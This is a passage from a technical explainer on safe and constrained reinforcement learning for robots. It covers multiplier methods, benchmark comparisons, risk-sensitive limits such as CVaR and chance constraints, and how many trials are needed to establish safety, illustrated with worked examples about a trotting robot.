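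The algorithm adds regularisation terms that discourage extreme policies and a large multiplier λ. The term on λ damps its swings but also changes where the cost settles. If each update shrinks λ slightly, by a factor of 1 − ητ, then λ stops changing only when the cost J_C exceeds the threshold d by τλ. With d = 25, τ = 0.05 and λ = 10, the cost settles at 25.5. A designer who fixes τ has to lower the threshold by the same amount to compensate.

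Whether episodes with few overloads make up for episodes with many depends on the kind of damage. If gears wear in proportion to the number of overloads, policies that alternate between 35 and 15 overloads per episode wear them exactly as much as policies that all cause 25. But if a motor overheats during an episode with 35 overloads, a later episode with fewer does not repair it.

Benchmarks can avoid the problem by counting only the cost above the threshold. Tomilin and colleagues measure the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the threshold. The alternating policies would score 5 / 25 = 0.2, whereas a constant cost of 25 would score zero. In a task where a simulated humanoid had to run below a speed limit, every method they measured finished within the limit, but all except one overshot during training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the threshold itself.

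### What large simulated budgets have shown

Policies may finish above the limit because training stopped too early. Simulated benchmarks are a good way to test this explanation because they allow far more practice than any physical robot could withstand.

In Safety Gym, the 2019 benchmark by Ray and colleagues, methods that use a Lagrange multiplier enforced the limit more reliably than CPO. Approximation errors left CPO above the limit in nearly all environments. This reversed the 2017 result, in which CPO did better than a primal-dual method on simpler tasks. Safety Gymnasium, a later extension of the benchmark by other researchers, commonly uses a threshold of 25.

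Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, used seven of its tasks to compare their own method with ten others. They ran each method five times, for 20 million steps per run, which is 80 times the trotting robot's 250,000. They set the threshold to zero, so no unsafe event was acceptable. Of all the combinations of method and task, only CPO with a hopping robot finished with an average cost of 0.0.

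Many final policies exceeded the threshold of zero by enough that they would also have failed a threshold of 25. A smaller miss might not have mattered much. When a simulated point-shaped robot had to reach goals among hazards, the average cost was 42 for PPO-Lag, 88 for FOCOPS and 110 for CUP. FOCOPS and CUP limit each policy change much as CPO does. The PID version of PPO-Lag had a cost of 17 on that task but 34 when a car had to push a box. CPO had lower costs, between 4 and 13 on the four hardest tasks, but its return on those tasks was negative.

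The zero threshold in these results is harder on multipliers than an ordinary threshold would be, because the excess can never be negative and so λ can only rise. Wagner and colleagues note that the outcome depends heavily on where λ starts. If it starts low, the robot is unsafe for a long time, and if it starts high, the robot may never learn the task.

Wagner and colleagues attribute CPO's poor return to its recovery step, which ignores reward and is used when no policy within the trust region meets the limit. The directions of CPO's updates suggest that, with a threshold of zero, it was in recovery for much of its training. Wagner and colleagues therefore designed SB-TRPO to aim in each update for only a fixed share, usually 75%, of the largest cost reduction that the trust region allows. If the current cost is 40 and the best possible update would lower it to 32, CPO's recovery step aims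 for the full reduction of 8, while SB-TRPO aims for 6 and uses the rest of the permitted change to improve return. SB-TRPO earned positive returns in every task, but on the four hardest it completed only 66% to 79% of episodes without a violation. Even the methods designed to stay within the limit fell short on those tasks, so Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to rare cost signals and to noise in gradients estimated from finite samples. They do not address safety during training, and assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting.

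CRAX used far more steps, with 500 million per run and ten runs for each method and task. A single robot making 50 decisions per second would have to move without stopping for almost four months to complete one run. There are eight tasks with three difficulty levels each, and a final policy counts as safe if its average cost is below 25. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of tasks. The last column gives the number of tasks in which a method had the highest return among the safe methods.

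| Method | How it handles cost | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Safe, all 24 | Best safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | limited policy change | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | PID multiplier | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | penalty that grows with violations | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | switches between reward and cost | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
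| PPO-Sauté | robot observes its remaining budget | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

In 45 of the 144 combinations of method and task, the final policy failed to meet the limit after half a billion steps. All six methods had the same budget, but the number of tasks they finished safely ranged from 6 to 23, so a small budget alone can't explain the failures, and how a method handles cost also matters. CRPO's update rule, for example, can itself lead to violations. It takes a step towards more reward whenever the estimated cost is within the limit and a step towards less cost otherwise, so nothing in the rule makes it stop short of the limit.

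PPO-Lag's results also show that finishing above the threshold is avoidable. It finished safely in 23 tasks, although it had the best safe return in only two of them. SAC-Lag, an off-policy relative, met the limit of 25 in all four tasks Tomilin and colleagues tested it on, and its final cost was far below the limit in two of them, at 5.4 and 0.4. Its multiplier responded to the cost of whole episodes, much like the correction in Safe SLAC.

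Some of the close cases in these counts may be due to chance. Even with ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for a final score extended between about 5% and 30% of the average on either side, which is 1.25 to 7.5 for a policy with an average cost of 25. Neither benchmark repeated the same comparison with different budgets, so it is unclear how many of the unsafe policies longer training would have corrected. The results are also weak evidence either way about a robot limited to 250,000 steps, which has one two-thousandth of the practice that these learners had.

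### A rule that approaches the limit from below

The straight-line prediction failed on the curve 100v² because it left out the curve's bend. Robust safe gradient flow is an update rule that accounts for the bend. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) designed it to produce a policy that satisfies the constraint at every update, so that training could stop at any time (*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*).

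Let g_R and g_C be the gradients of return and cost, the directions in which a change to the network's parameters raises each of them fastest. At every update, the algorithm chooses the direction ξ that is closest to g_R among those that satisfy

α(J_C(π) − d) + g_C · ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0.

It then changes the parameters by hξ, where h is the step size. The product g_C · ξ is the rate at which the cost changes along ξ. While the policy is below the limit d, the first term is negative, so the cost can rise, but by less as it approaches d. Above the limit, the term is positive and the cost has to fall. The last term penalises the length of the step to account for curvature.

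For the robot with cost 100v², take α = 1, β = 200 and h = 0.5, and suppose the return always favours going faster. At 0.3 metres per second, the condition is −16 + 60ξ + 100ξ² ≤ 0, so ξ can be at most 0.2. Because h = 0.5, the speed rises by half of that, to 0.4, and the cost becomes 16. The next policies cost 20.3, 22.6 and 23.8. The cost approaches the threshold of 25 without exceeding it, whereas the straight-line method raised it from 9 to 32.1 in one update.

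This works because β is large enough. The theory requires h to be smaller than both 1/α and β/L, where L is an upper limit on how quickly the gradient of the cost can change. In the example, L is 200. For a neural network on a real robot, somebody would have to know L or a safe upper limit for it. If the true value is higher than the value used, the guarantee fails.

The 2025 analysis also required estimates that are right on average. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, dropped this requirement. They show that if the first policy meets the limit, then with high probability every policy up to π_K satisfies

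J_C(π_k) ≤ d + ζ + ε + (√p × ζ′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh)).

The bias of the cost estimate is at most ζ, and the bias of each component of the cost gradient estimate is at most ζ′. The network has p parameters. The sampling error ε comes from estimating the cost and its gradient from a limited number of rollouts, and it shrinks as that number grows. The theorem also assumes that the condition on ξ has a solution at every update. If the first policy is over the limit, each update multiplies its excess by 1 − αh until the excess reaches the level in the formula.

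With unbiased estimates, ζ and ζ′ are both zero, but ε remains in the bound. Using the values from the example and ε = 1, the bound is 25 + 1 + 1/200, or about 26. Unbiased estimates therefore do not guarantee that every policy stays at or below 25, and a designer who wants that guarantee has to set the threshold at about 24. Biased estimates, which cost critics tend to produce, raise the bound further, and more rollouts do not remove that increase.

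Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles, all in simulation. The algorithm first makes an ordinary PPO update. If the change satisfies the condition on ξ, the algorithm keeps it, and otherwise it uses the direction from the rule instead. In the squatting task, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. The method was safer than PPO-Lag at a very similar return, and better than CPO on both safety and return. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight varied from task to task.

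Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions. They used fewer rollouts and larger steps than it requires, and they have no tight bounds on the biases in their estimates. One source of bias in the squatting task is that the algorithm sums the cost over stretches of 24 steps, about half a second, while an episode lasts ten seconds.

The theorem also guarantees almost nothing at these settings. For the humanoid, α was 0.00002, β was 1 and h was 0.5. Squatting took about 6,000 updates, over which the factor 1 − αh would shrink an initial excess by only 6%. Because α is so small, a sampling error of 0.1 makes the last term of the bound at least 250, while the discounted cost in that task cannot exceed 100. Every policy then satisfies the bound, as happens with CPO's bound at ordinary settings. The low violation rates in these experiments are evidence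 that the update rule works well in simulation, but the theorem does not explain them.

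## What randomness does to a constraint on average cost

A learner can keep its expected cost exactly at the threshold and still damage the robot, because an average does not show how the cost varies between episodes. Suppose the trotting robot has a policy that completes nine episodes in ten without overloading a joint. In the other one it catches a foot on a cable, and the motors strain for 250 steps. An episode costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 250 with probability 0.1, so

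J_C = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 250 = 25.

The policy's average cost meets the threshold of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of 250. The standard deviation of the cost is √(0.9 × 25² + 0.1 × 225²) = 75, three times the mean.

### Where the randomness comes from

Some of the variation comes from the robot and its surroundings. The cable lies in a slightly different place each time, the floor is uneven, and the motors respond differently when they are warm. Training can teach the robot to cope with this variation but cannot remove it.

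The policy also adds randomness, because during training it usually draws each action from a probability distribution so that the robot tries new movements. J_C averages over this exploration noise as well as over randomness in the surroundings. An engineer can switch off the noise when training ends.

The learner has to estimate J_C from a small sample of episodes, so the estimate varies by chance even if the policy and the surroundings stay the same. More episodes make the estimate more accurate without making the policy safer.

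Because exploration noise affects J_C, a policy tested without it can look safer than the one that gathered the data. Suppose the robot steps over the cable once per episode and catches its foot if the foot is more than 1.28 cm lower than intended. Exploration noise moves the foot up or down with a standard deviation of 0.8 cm, and the uneven floor adds 0.6 cm. If the two are independent and normally distributed, their combined standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 cm, and the foot catches in 10% of episodes. With the noise switched off, only the floor's 0.6 cm remains, so the foot catches in about 1.6% of episodes and the expected cost is about 4. Both measurements are correct, but safety during training depends on the noisy policy's cost, because the robot trained with that policy.

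Testing a policy with its randomness switched off can also make it look worse. The policy that tosses a coin to choose between a fast gait and a gentle one meets the limit on average, but a test that always uses the fast gait measures a cost of 40.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, note that actions drawn at random from the policy's distribution violate constraints more easily. Their algorithm draws several actions at each step, and the robot performs the one with the lowest predicted cost. In two simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, the algorithm had few violations during training and the highest return of six methods. It also changes the cost critic and the multiplier, so the choice of action may explain only part of the result. Because the predictions are noisy, choosing the lowest one favours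 actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

A small sample affects the multiplier λ. Suppose the learner updates λ after every ten episodes with a step size of 0.1. None of the ten episodes has any cost with probability 0.9^10, or 0.35. The estimated cost is then 0 and λ falls by 2.5, so the learner relaxes its penalty even though, on average, one episode in ten is still a severe violation. Exactly one bad episode, which has probability 0.39, leaves λ unchanged. Two or more, which have probability 0.26, raise it by at least 2.5.

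These changes cancel on average, but the robot still has to run the policies produced when λ is too low. The proportional term that damped the multiplier's swings can make this worse. With K_P = 0.1 and a previous estimate of exactly 25, ten episodes without cost would lower λ by 5 instead of 2.5.

### Limits on the bad episodes

A designer who can't accept one severe violation in ten episodes can limit something other than the mean. Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, allow limits on the variance, on the probability of reaching bad states, and on conditional value-at-risk. Write C for the cost of one episode. A limit on the probability of violation, also called a chance constraint, requires

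Pr(C > 25) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.05, the example fails because the probability is 0.1. With δ = 0.1 it passes, and it would still pass if each bad episode cost 1,000, because only the number of violations matters, not their size.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) also takes the size into account. It is the mean cost of the worst share q of episodes, and the usual formula is

CVaR_q(C) = min over ν of [ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / q].

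The best value of ν is the cost that separates the worst episodes from the rest. For q = 0.2 in the example, the minimum is at ν = 0 and equals 25 / 0.2 = 125. This is the average cost of the worst fifth of episodes, since half of them cost 250 and the other half cost nothing.

An almost-sure limit requires Pr(C ≤ 25) = 1, so the probability that an episode exceeds the threshold must be zero. The table applies each limit to the example. Its last column shows how rare episodes with a cost of 250 would have to become if all others still had zero cost.

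| Limit | Value in the example | Met? | Bad episodes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | 25 | yes | 1 in 10 |
| Probability of exceeding 25 at most 0.05 | 0.10 | no | 1 in 20 |
| Mean of the worst half at most 25 | 50 | no | 1 in 20 |
| Mean of the worst tenth at most 25 | 250 | no | 1 in 100 |
| Every episode at most 25 (almost surely) | 250 | no | none |

Enforcing a chance constraint requires knowing how often episodes exceed the limit. A CVaR constraint also requires knowing how bad those episodes are, and an almost-sure limit requires knowing everything that could happen, however unlikely. In the cable example, normally distributed exploration noise makes an almost-sure limit impossible to meet because it can lower the foot by any amount. The engineer would have to cap the noise or block dangerous commands, and the unevenness of the floor would also need a known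 maximum.

### Estimating the worst episodes

The mean of the worst tenth is harder to estimate than the overall mean because it depends on fewer episodes. In a sample of ten, the estimate is the cost of the worst episode. In the example, that cost is 0 with probability 0.35 and 250 with probability 0.65, so the estimate averages about 163, although the true value is 250. The estimate of the overall mean from the same ten episodes is noisy but correct on average.

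The CVaR estimate is too low because the formula takes a minimum over ν, and the minimum tends to fall where the sample happens to underestimate. With 100 episodes the average estimate rises to about 220, still 30 below the true value. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) adds that sample estimates of CVaR can get worse when many variables describe the robot's state.

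A critic that predicts the whole distribution of future cost can reduce the need to wait for rare episodes. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) used a critic that predicts the distribution of return, and calculated CVaR from it with a formula. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to safety. Its algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic, applies the constraint to the CVaR of the predicted cost and adjusts the weight on cost accordingly. In the example, with q = 0.1 and an accurate critic, the weight would rise because 250 is above the threshold, whereas an ordinary multiplier would not change.

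The result depends on the shape of the predicted distribution. If cost were normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the mean of the worst tenth would be m + 1.755s and the mean of the worst half m + 0.8s. With m = 25 and s = 75, these formulas give about 157 and 85, but the true values in the example are 250 and 50. The normal distribution fits poorly because cost in the example takes only two values.

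Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, warn that a normal approximation may underestimate the cost. They also tried quantile regression, which estimates the cost that a given share of episodes stay below, and found that it led to more cautious behaviour. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, used a neural network to estimate these quantiles and found that an accurate estimate of the upper tail greatly improved learners that try to avoid bad episodes.

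In its original tests, worst-case soft actor-critic controlled risk better than methods that limit only the expected cost. In Zhang and colleagues' two navigation tasks, however, it kept violations low but lost a lot of return. Researchers still use the approach. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a multi-agent version with a separate CVaR limit and multiplier for each agent.

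### Keeping every episode within the limit

A random policy can produce bad episodes even in a completely predictable environment. In an example by Castellano and colleagues, going left earns reward and does one unit of damage, and the best policy under a limit on average damage goes left with a fixed probability. For an average of 25, that probability is 25/26, and the damage exceeds 25 in (25/26)^26, or 36%, of episodes. A policy that counts the damage so far can avoid exceeding 25.

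Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned this counting into a general method. They add the remaining budget z to the robot's observations. Without discounting, z starts at the threshold d and falls by the cost of each step:

z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t.

Once z is negative, a fixed penalty replaces the normal reward at every step. The constraint is then part of the environment, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the policy. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy whose expected penalty is finite satisfies the limit almost surely. In practice, training needs a finite penalty, so it only approximates this result.

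In the cable example, the 250 overloads happen one step at a time, so the robot has time to react. After 20 of them, its budget is down to 5, and it can let the trapped leg go slack. If a single step could add 250 to the total, observing the budget during the episode would not help, because the robot would exceed the limit before it could respond.

Sootla and colleagues tested the Sauté method on two pendulum tasks, a robot arm and navigation tasks in Safety Gym. They trained each policy five times and ran 100 test episodes per policy. In the double-pendulum task, CPO and a method with a multiplier met the limit on average by incurring high costs from some starting positions and low costs from others. The Sauté version performed best overall. On the navigation tasks it still exceeded the limit a few times, but the two competing methods did so regularly while earning more return on average.

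Sootla and colleagues describe some of their policies as safe with probability one, but such tests cannot show this. A failure that occurs once in a thousand episodes has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500. They also state that the method does not address violations during training, when the robot learns the consequences of using up its budget by exceeding it. In the CRAX benchmark, the PPO version of Sauté usually failed to meet even the weaker limit on average cost.

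Learning which actions are safe almost surely takes more data when the dangerous outcomes are rare. Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest budget k that makes an action a in state s safe:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)].

The probabilities do not appear in this formula. If stepping over the cable can lead to 250 overloads that the robot cannot stop, a budget of 25 rules it out, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. The learner only has to discover which outcomes are possible. With high probability, it does so if it tries every action in every state at least

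N = (1/μ) × log(2S²A / δ)

times, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, δ the allowed probability of missing something, and μ the probability of the rarest outcome. With 100 states, 10 actions and δ = 0.05, N is about 152 for μ = 0.1 and about 15,200 for μ = 0.001.

Castellano and colleagues consider this efficient because the learner does not need to estimate any probability accurately. But their calculation assumes a sampler that can try any action in any state as often as needed, and a physical robot cannot try the dangerous actions 152 times to identify them.

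### Allowing for moves that go astray

Knowing how randomly the robot moves can help avoid some of those dangerous trials. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that must reach a goal without entering any state whose danger exceeds a threshold. The robot starts in a known safe region and knows how its moves vary, but must measure the danger as it goes. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction an error bar, estimates the danger in places the robot has not visited. The robot may aim for a place only if the top of the error bar there is below the threshold.

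Shinde and colleagues compare their method, Safe Stochastic Explorer, with a 2019 algorithm that checks the danger only where a move is supposed to end. Their method checks every place the move might end. On a grid, it also requires a safe route from each of those places back to the known safe region. In continuous spaces, it drops this requirement and accepts a small probability of ending up somewhere unsafe.

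The first tests used a vehicle in eight simulated landscapes. On the grid, a move had a 35% chance of going as intended and otherwise ended in one of two neighbouring cells. A simulated arm then had to push past objects of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. The "relaxed" versions shrink the error bars by 1% whenever the robot finds no suitable place to go next, down to a fixed minimum. The last column is the remainder after the other two.

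| Test | Method | Reached the goal safely | Violated the limit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 runs | 2019 method | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Grid, 80 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | 2019 method | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | 2019 method, relaxed | 48.2% | 51.3% | 0.5% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
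| Continuous, 425 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.7% |
| Objects, 55 runs | 2019 method, relaxed | 36.4% | 50.9% | 12.7% |
| Objects, 55 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed, less assumed noise | 81.8% | 3.6% | 14.5% |
| Objects, 55 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed, more assumed noise | 76.4% | 0% | 23.6% |

Shinde and colleagues then raised the standard deviation of the noise in the continuous landscapes from about 0.32 to 0.55, compared with an intended step of 0.5. The violation rate of Safe Stochastic Explorer rose more slowly than that of the 2019 method, but its standard version became so cautious that it lost much of its advantage in reaching the goal. The relaxed version kept a substantially higher success rate, with fewer violations than either version of the 2019 method.

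In these experiments, the algorithm knew the amount of noise almost exactly. On a real robot, an engineer would have to estimate the noise, and an estimate that is too low makes dangerous places look safe. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the method's violations and failures to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

They also ran the method on a real robot arm, which had to push past snack cans filled with different amounts of rock and foam. In both arrangements they show, the arm reached the goal and kept every can within the tipping limit. A simple controller that ignored the cans and moved straight to the goal knocked cans over, but that is an easy baseline to beat. Two arrangements are also too few to measure how often the method violates the constraint.

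### When caution prevents the robot from finishing

The results with Safe Stochastic Explorer partly support the common objection that stricter limits make a robot too cautious to complete its task. In the continuous landscapes, the standard version left 22.8% of runs unfinished without a violation. Relaxing it reduced that share to 1.7%, but violations rose from 6.8% to 9.9%. In the object tests, assuming more noise reduced violations from two to none and successes from 45 to 42. Differences that small could be due to chance.

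But caution also helped the standard version reach the goal far more often than the 2019 method, because fewer of its runs ended in a violation. The objection is strongest when a robot can violate the limit and carry on, because the episode can still earn a high return. For a robot that can break, the return lost to caution has to be weighed against the return lost while waiting for repairs.

A learner may also be too cautious because it lacks information. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from the policy in the double-pendulum task, costs fell well below the limit and performance got much worse. Without that information, a policy has to behave as if little of the budget remains. Including the remaining budget in the policy's input let it use more of the budget under the same limit.

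Sootla and colleagues concede that an almost-sure limit can be too restrictive for some applications. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Older reachability methods classify states by whether the robot can avoid every violation from them. In a random environment, even the best policy has some chance of a violation from many states, so this strict classification would exclude most of what the robot needs to do.

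Their method, RESPO, replaces the division with φ(s), the probability that the robot will ever enter an unsafe state if it starts from s and follows its policy. This probability is 1 if s is already unsafe. Otherwise it is the average of φ over the possible next states. Just before the robot steps over the cable, φ is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, assuming the rest of the episode is safe. A critic can learn φ from single steps in much the same way as it learns expected cost.

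RESPO uses the value of φ under the safest policy to decide how to weight reward against reducing violations. If even the safest policy has a 10% chance of a violation from a given state, the robot continues to pursue reward from there but also tries to reduce violations. Ganai and colleagues report high returns with few or no violations in simulated robot tasks.

But for a robot with an allowance of 25 overloads, φ is useful only if the designer defines a violation as exceeding the allowance and includes the remaining allowance in the state. If a single overload counts as a violation, a robot that overloads one joint once per episode has a φ of 1, while the robot that strains for 250 steps in every tenth episode has a φ of 0.1.

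## What a limited number of robot trials can establish

The trotting robot trains for 250 episodes, so a violation that happens in one episode out of a thousand will probably not appear during training. The sample budget therefore limits how much anyone can learn about the robot's safety.

The total harm permitted during training depends on both the sample budget, which limits how much data the learner can collect, and the cost threshold, which limits the average harm per episode. With 250 episodes and a threshold of 25 overloaded steps, the robot may overload its joints 6,250 times. Doubling the sample budget would give better evidence of safety, but at the same threshold it would also double the permitted overloads to 12,500. If the gears can survive only 5,000 overloads in total, the robot can run 200 episodes with 25 overloads each, or 500 with 10 each.

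### Robot hours and simulated steps

In recent experiments, real robot arms needed between a few minutes and a few hours of training per task. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained arms on six tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector and opening a drawer with a hook. Their system, AutoSERL, starts from one demonstration. It guides the arm back towards the demonstrated path when it strays more than 2 cm, and replays part of the demonstration when the arm gets stuck. The shortest training time after which the arm succeeded in all 50 test episodes was 8 minutes for both insertion tasks and 25 to 45 minutes for the other four. HIL-SERL, an earlier system in which a person watches and corrects the robot, took 6 to 70 minutes on the same tasks.

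In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents (language-model programs that write and run software) revised the training code between trials. With one robot, learning to insert pins into 4 mm holes took more than an hour and a half, and learning to push a T-shaped block into place took about five hours. With eight robots, the times fell to about 40 minutes and two hours. Eight robots running for 40 minutes is 5.3 robot-hours, so the fleet finished sooner but occupied more robot time in total. The robots were idle for part of that time, while the agents read logs and wrote code.

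Experiments on simulated benchmarks with a cost threshold use far more practice. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) tested three methods on simulated navigation tasks with a cost threshold of 25 per 1,000-step episode. CPO and LAMBDA violated the constraint during training and needed about 1.5 million steps to satisfy it. That is 1,500 episodes, or about 21 hours at 20 steps per second. The table converts other simulated budgets at the same rate.

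| Training | Real or simulated | Steps | Time on one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSERL, six tasks | real | | 8 to 45 minutes |
| ENPIRE, pin insertion | real | | over 1.5 hours |
| ENPIRE, block pushing | real | | about 5 hours |
| Trotting robot | example | 250,000 | 3.5 hours |
| CPO and LAMBDA, until they met the threshold | simulated | 1.5 million | 21 hours |
| MICE | simulated | 10 million | 6 days |
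| Wagner and colleagues' comparison | simulated | 20 million | 12 days |
| CRAX | simulated | 500 million | 9.5 months |

The real and simulated tasks differ too much to compare their learning times directly. Neither AutoSERL nor ENPIRE had to keep an expected cost below a threshold, and both relied on prior knowledge to keep the arm safe. AutoSERL used the demonstration, and ENPIRE used fixed limits on the arm's movement, ending the trial when the arm crossed them. Their short times show how quickly a robot can learn a task with such help, but not how long it would take to learn to meet a cost threshold.

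The third method As and colleagues tested was their own, CERL, which learns several models of the environment and requires the policy to stay within the cost limit of 25 under the most pessimistic one. It was the only method that stayed within the limit throughout training. This evidence is encouraging but coarse, because they estimated each policy's cost from ten episodes and reported the median of five runs, which can be below 25 even when two of the runs are above it.

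### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Many theorems about constrained learning describe what happens as the number of updates approaches infinity. Castellano and colleagues object that primal-dual methods typically guarantee constraint satisfaction only in this limit and don't bound the number of violations during training.

Suppose two learners produce policies with these costs after k updates:

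J_C(π_k) = 25 + 100 × 0.9^k

J_C(π_k) = 25 + 100 / √k.

Both costs converge to the threshold of 25, but after 50 updates the first is 25.5 and the second is 39.1. The second learner needs 10,000 updates to come within 1 of the threshold, and neither cost ever falls below it. A theorem that proves only convergence applies equally to both learners, and would also apply to one whose first million policies overloaded a joint at every step. An engineer therefore cannot use it to determine which policy will be on the robot when the budget runs out.

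A bound for a finite number of updates is more useful if it is small for the number of updates the robot can make. Without such a bound, the engineer has to measure how the policy behaves.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each episode has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The probability of n episodes without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this falls to 5%:

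p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. At 20 steps per second, one episode of the trotting robot lasts 50 seconds.

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on p | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 42 minutes |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 42 hours |

The trotting robot runs each policy for five episodes. Even if none of the five violates the limit, the policy might still violate it in 45% of episodes. The 250 episodes of the whole training run give a bound of 1.2% only if every policy had the same violation probability p, but training is meant to change the policy.

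AutoSERL's 50 successes in 50 episodes give an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate, if the engineer chose the policy before testing it. The evidence is weaker if the engineer chose the policy after seeing the results. A policy that fails 6% of the time has a 4.5% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. Among 20 such policies tested independently, there is a 60% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Liu, Yu and colleagues looked for the shortest training time that gave 50 out of 50, and ENPIRE's agents had to work towards 50 consecutive successes, so both results carry some of this risk. Another 50 episodes with the chosen policy would give a fair test.

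ENPIRE's measure of success also allows the robot eight retries within a rollout. Xiao and colleagues want to reward recovery from mistakes, which makes sense when a pin misses its hole. A safety constraint would have to count every attempt, because a later success does not undo a collision.

Showing that the average cost is low enough can take even longer. The standard error of an average over n episodes is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the cost of one episode. For the policy whose episodes cost either 0 or 250, s is 75, and a standard error of 2.5 takes

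(75 / 2.5)² = 900 episodes,

or 12.5 hours. For a policy with a standard deviation of 15, 36 episodes are enough. Five episodes of the first policy give a standard error of 34, but the engineer may not notice how poor the estimate is. In 59% of such samples all five episodes cost 0, so the data show no variation at all.

These calculations also assume independent episodes. Successive episodes on one robot share the same floor, battery and gears, so 900 of them in one laboratory may contain much less information than 900 independent ones.

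### Rollouts required for every update

The theorem behind robust safe gradient flow, the update rule that approaches the threshold from below, includes a condition on the number of rollouts N before each update. For the cost estimate, Mestres and colleagues require

N ≥ 2B² log(4/δ) / ε².

B is the largest absolute value that the estimate from a single rollout can take, ε is the sampling error the designer accepts, and δ is the accepted probability of failure at one update. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of N independent values between −B and B is wrong by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−Nε² / 2B²). Setting this bound equal to δ/2 and solving for N gives the condition. The other half of δ covers errors in the gradient.

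Suppose the designer limits the probability that a rollout contains a violation. Each rollout then counts as a violation or not, so B = 1 is large enough, and ε = 0.05 means an error of five percentage points. With 100 updates and a 5% chance of failure over the whole of training, δ is 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, and

N ≥ 2 × log(8,000) / 0.0025 ≈ 7,200.

The 100 updates need about 720,000 rollouts in total. Episodes in Mestres and colleagues' experiments last 10 seconds, so at that length one robot would have to move for 83 days without a break. They trained in simulation, where thousands of copies of a robot can run at once.

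Accepting an error of ten percentage points instead of five cuts the time to a quarter, about 21 days. Accepting a 10% chance of failure instead of 5% saves only about 8%, because δ appears inside the logarithm.

The condition for the gradient asks for much more. With p now standing for the number of parameters in the policy and B′ for the largest absolute value of one component of a single rollout's gradient estimate, it is

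N ≥ 2pB′² log(4p/δ) / ε².

For a small network with 10,000 parameters, and B′ = 1 for illustration, N is about 146 million. One update would then take 46 years of robot time.

These numbers are enough for the guarantee, but a learner may be safe with far fewer rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible values, so it must allow for the worst distribution within that range. The trotting robot's excess over its threshold lies between −25 and 975, so B is 975. With ε = 2.5 and the same δ, the condition requires 2.7 million rollouts. If the standard deviation is 75 and the averages follow a normal distribution, about 12,000 rollouts give the same confidence.

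### The price of a policy with no violation

Other theorems give the amount of data that any learner needs, whatever its update rule. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study problems with S states, A actions and a discount factor γ. In what they call relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may fall short of the best return by ε and exceed the threshold by ε. Up to constants and logarithms, this takes

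SA log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples, the same as a problem with no constraint. In strict feasibility, the returned policy may still fall short on return but must not exceed the threshold at all. This takes

SA log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²)

samples. The new quantity ζ is the Slater constant, the gap between the threshold and the cost of the safest possible policy:

ζ = d − min J_C(π).

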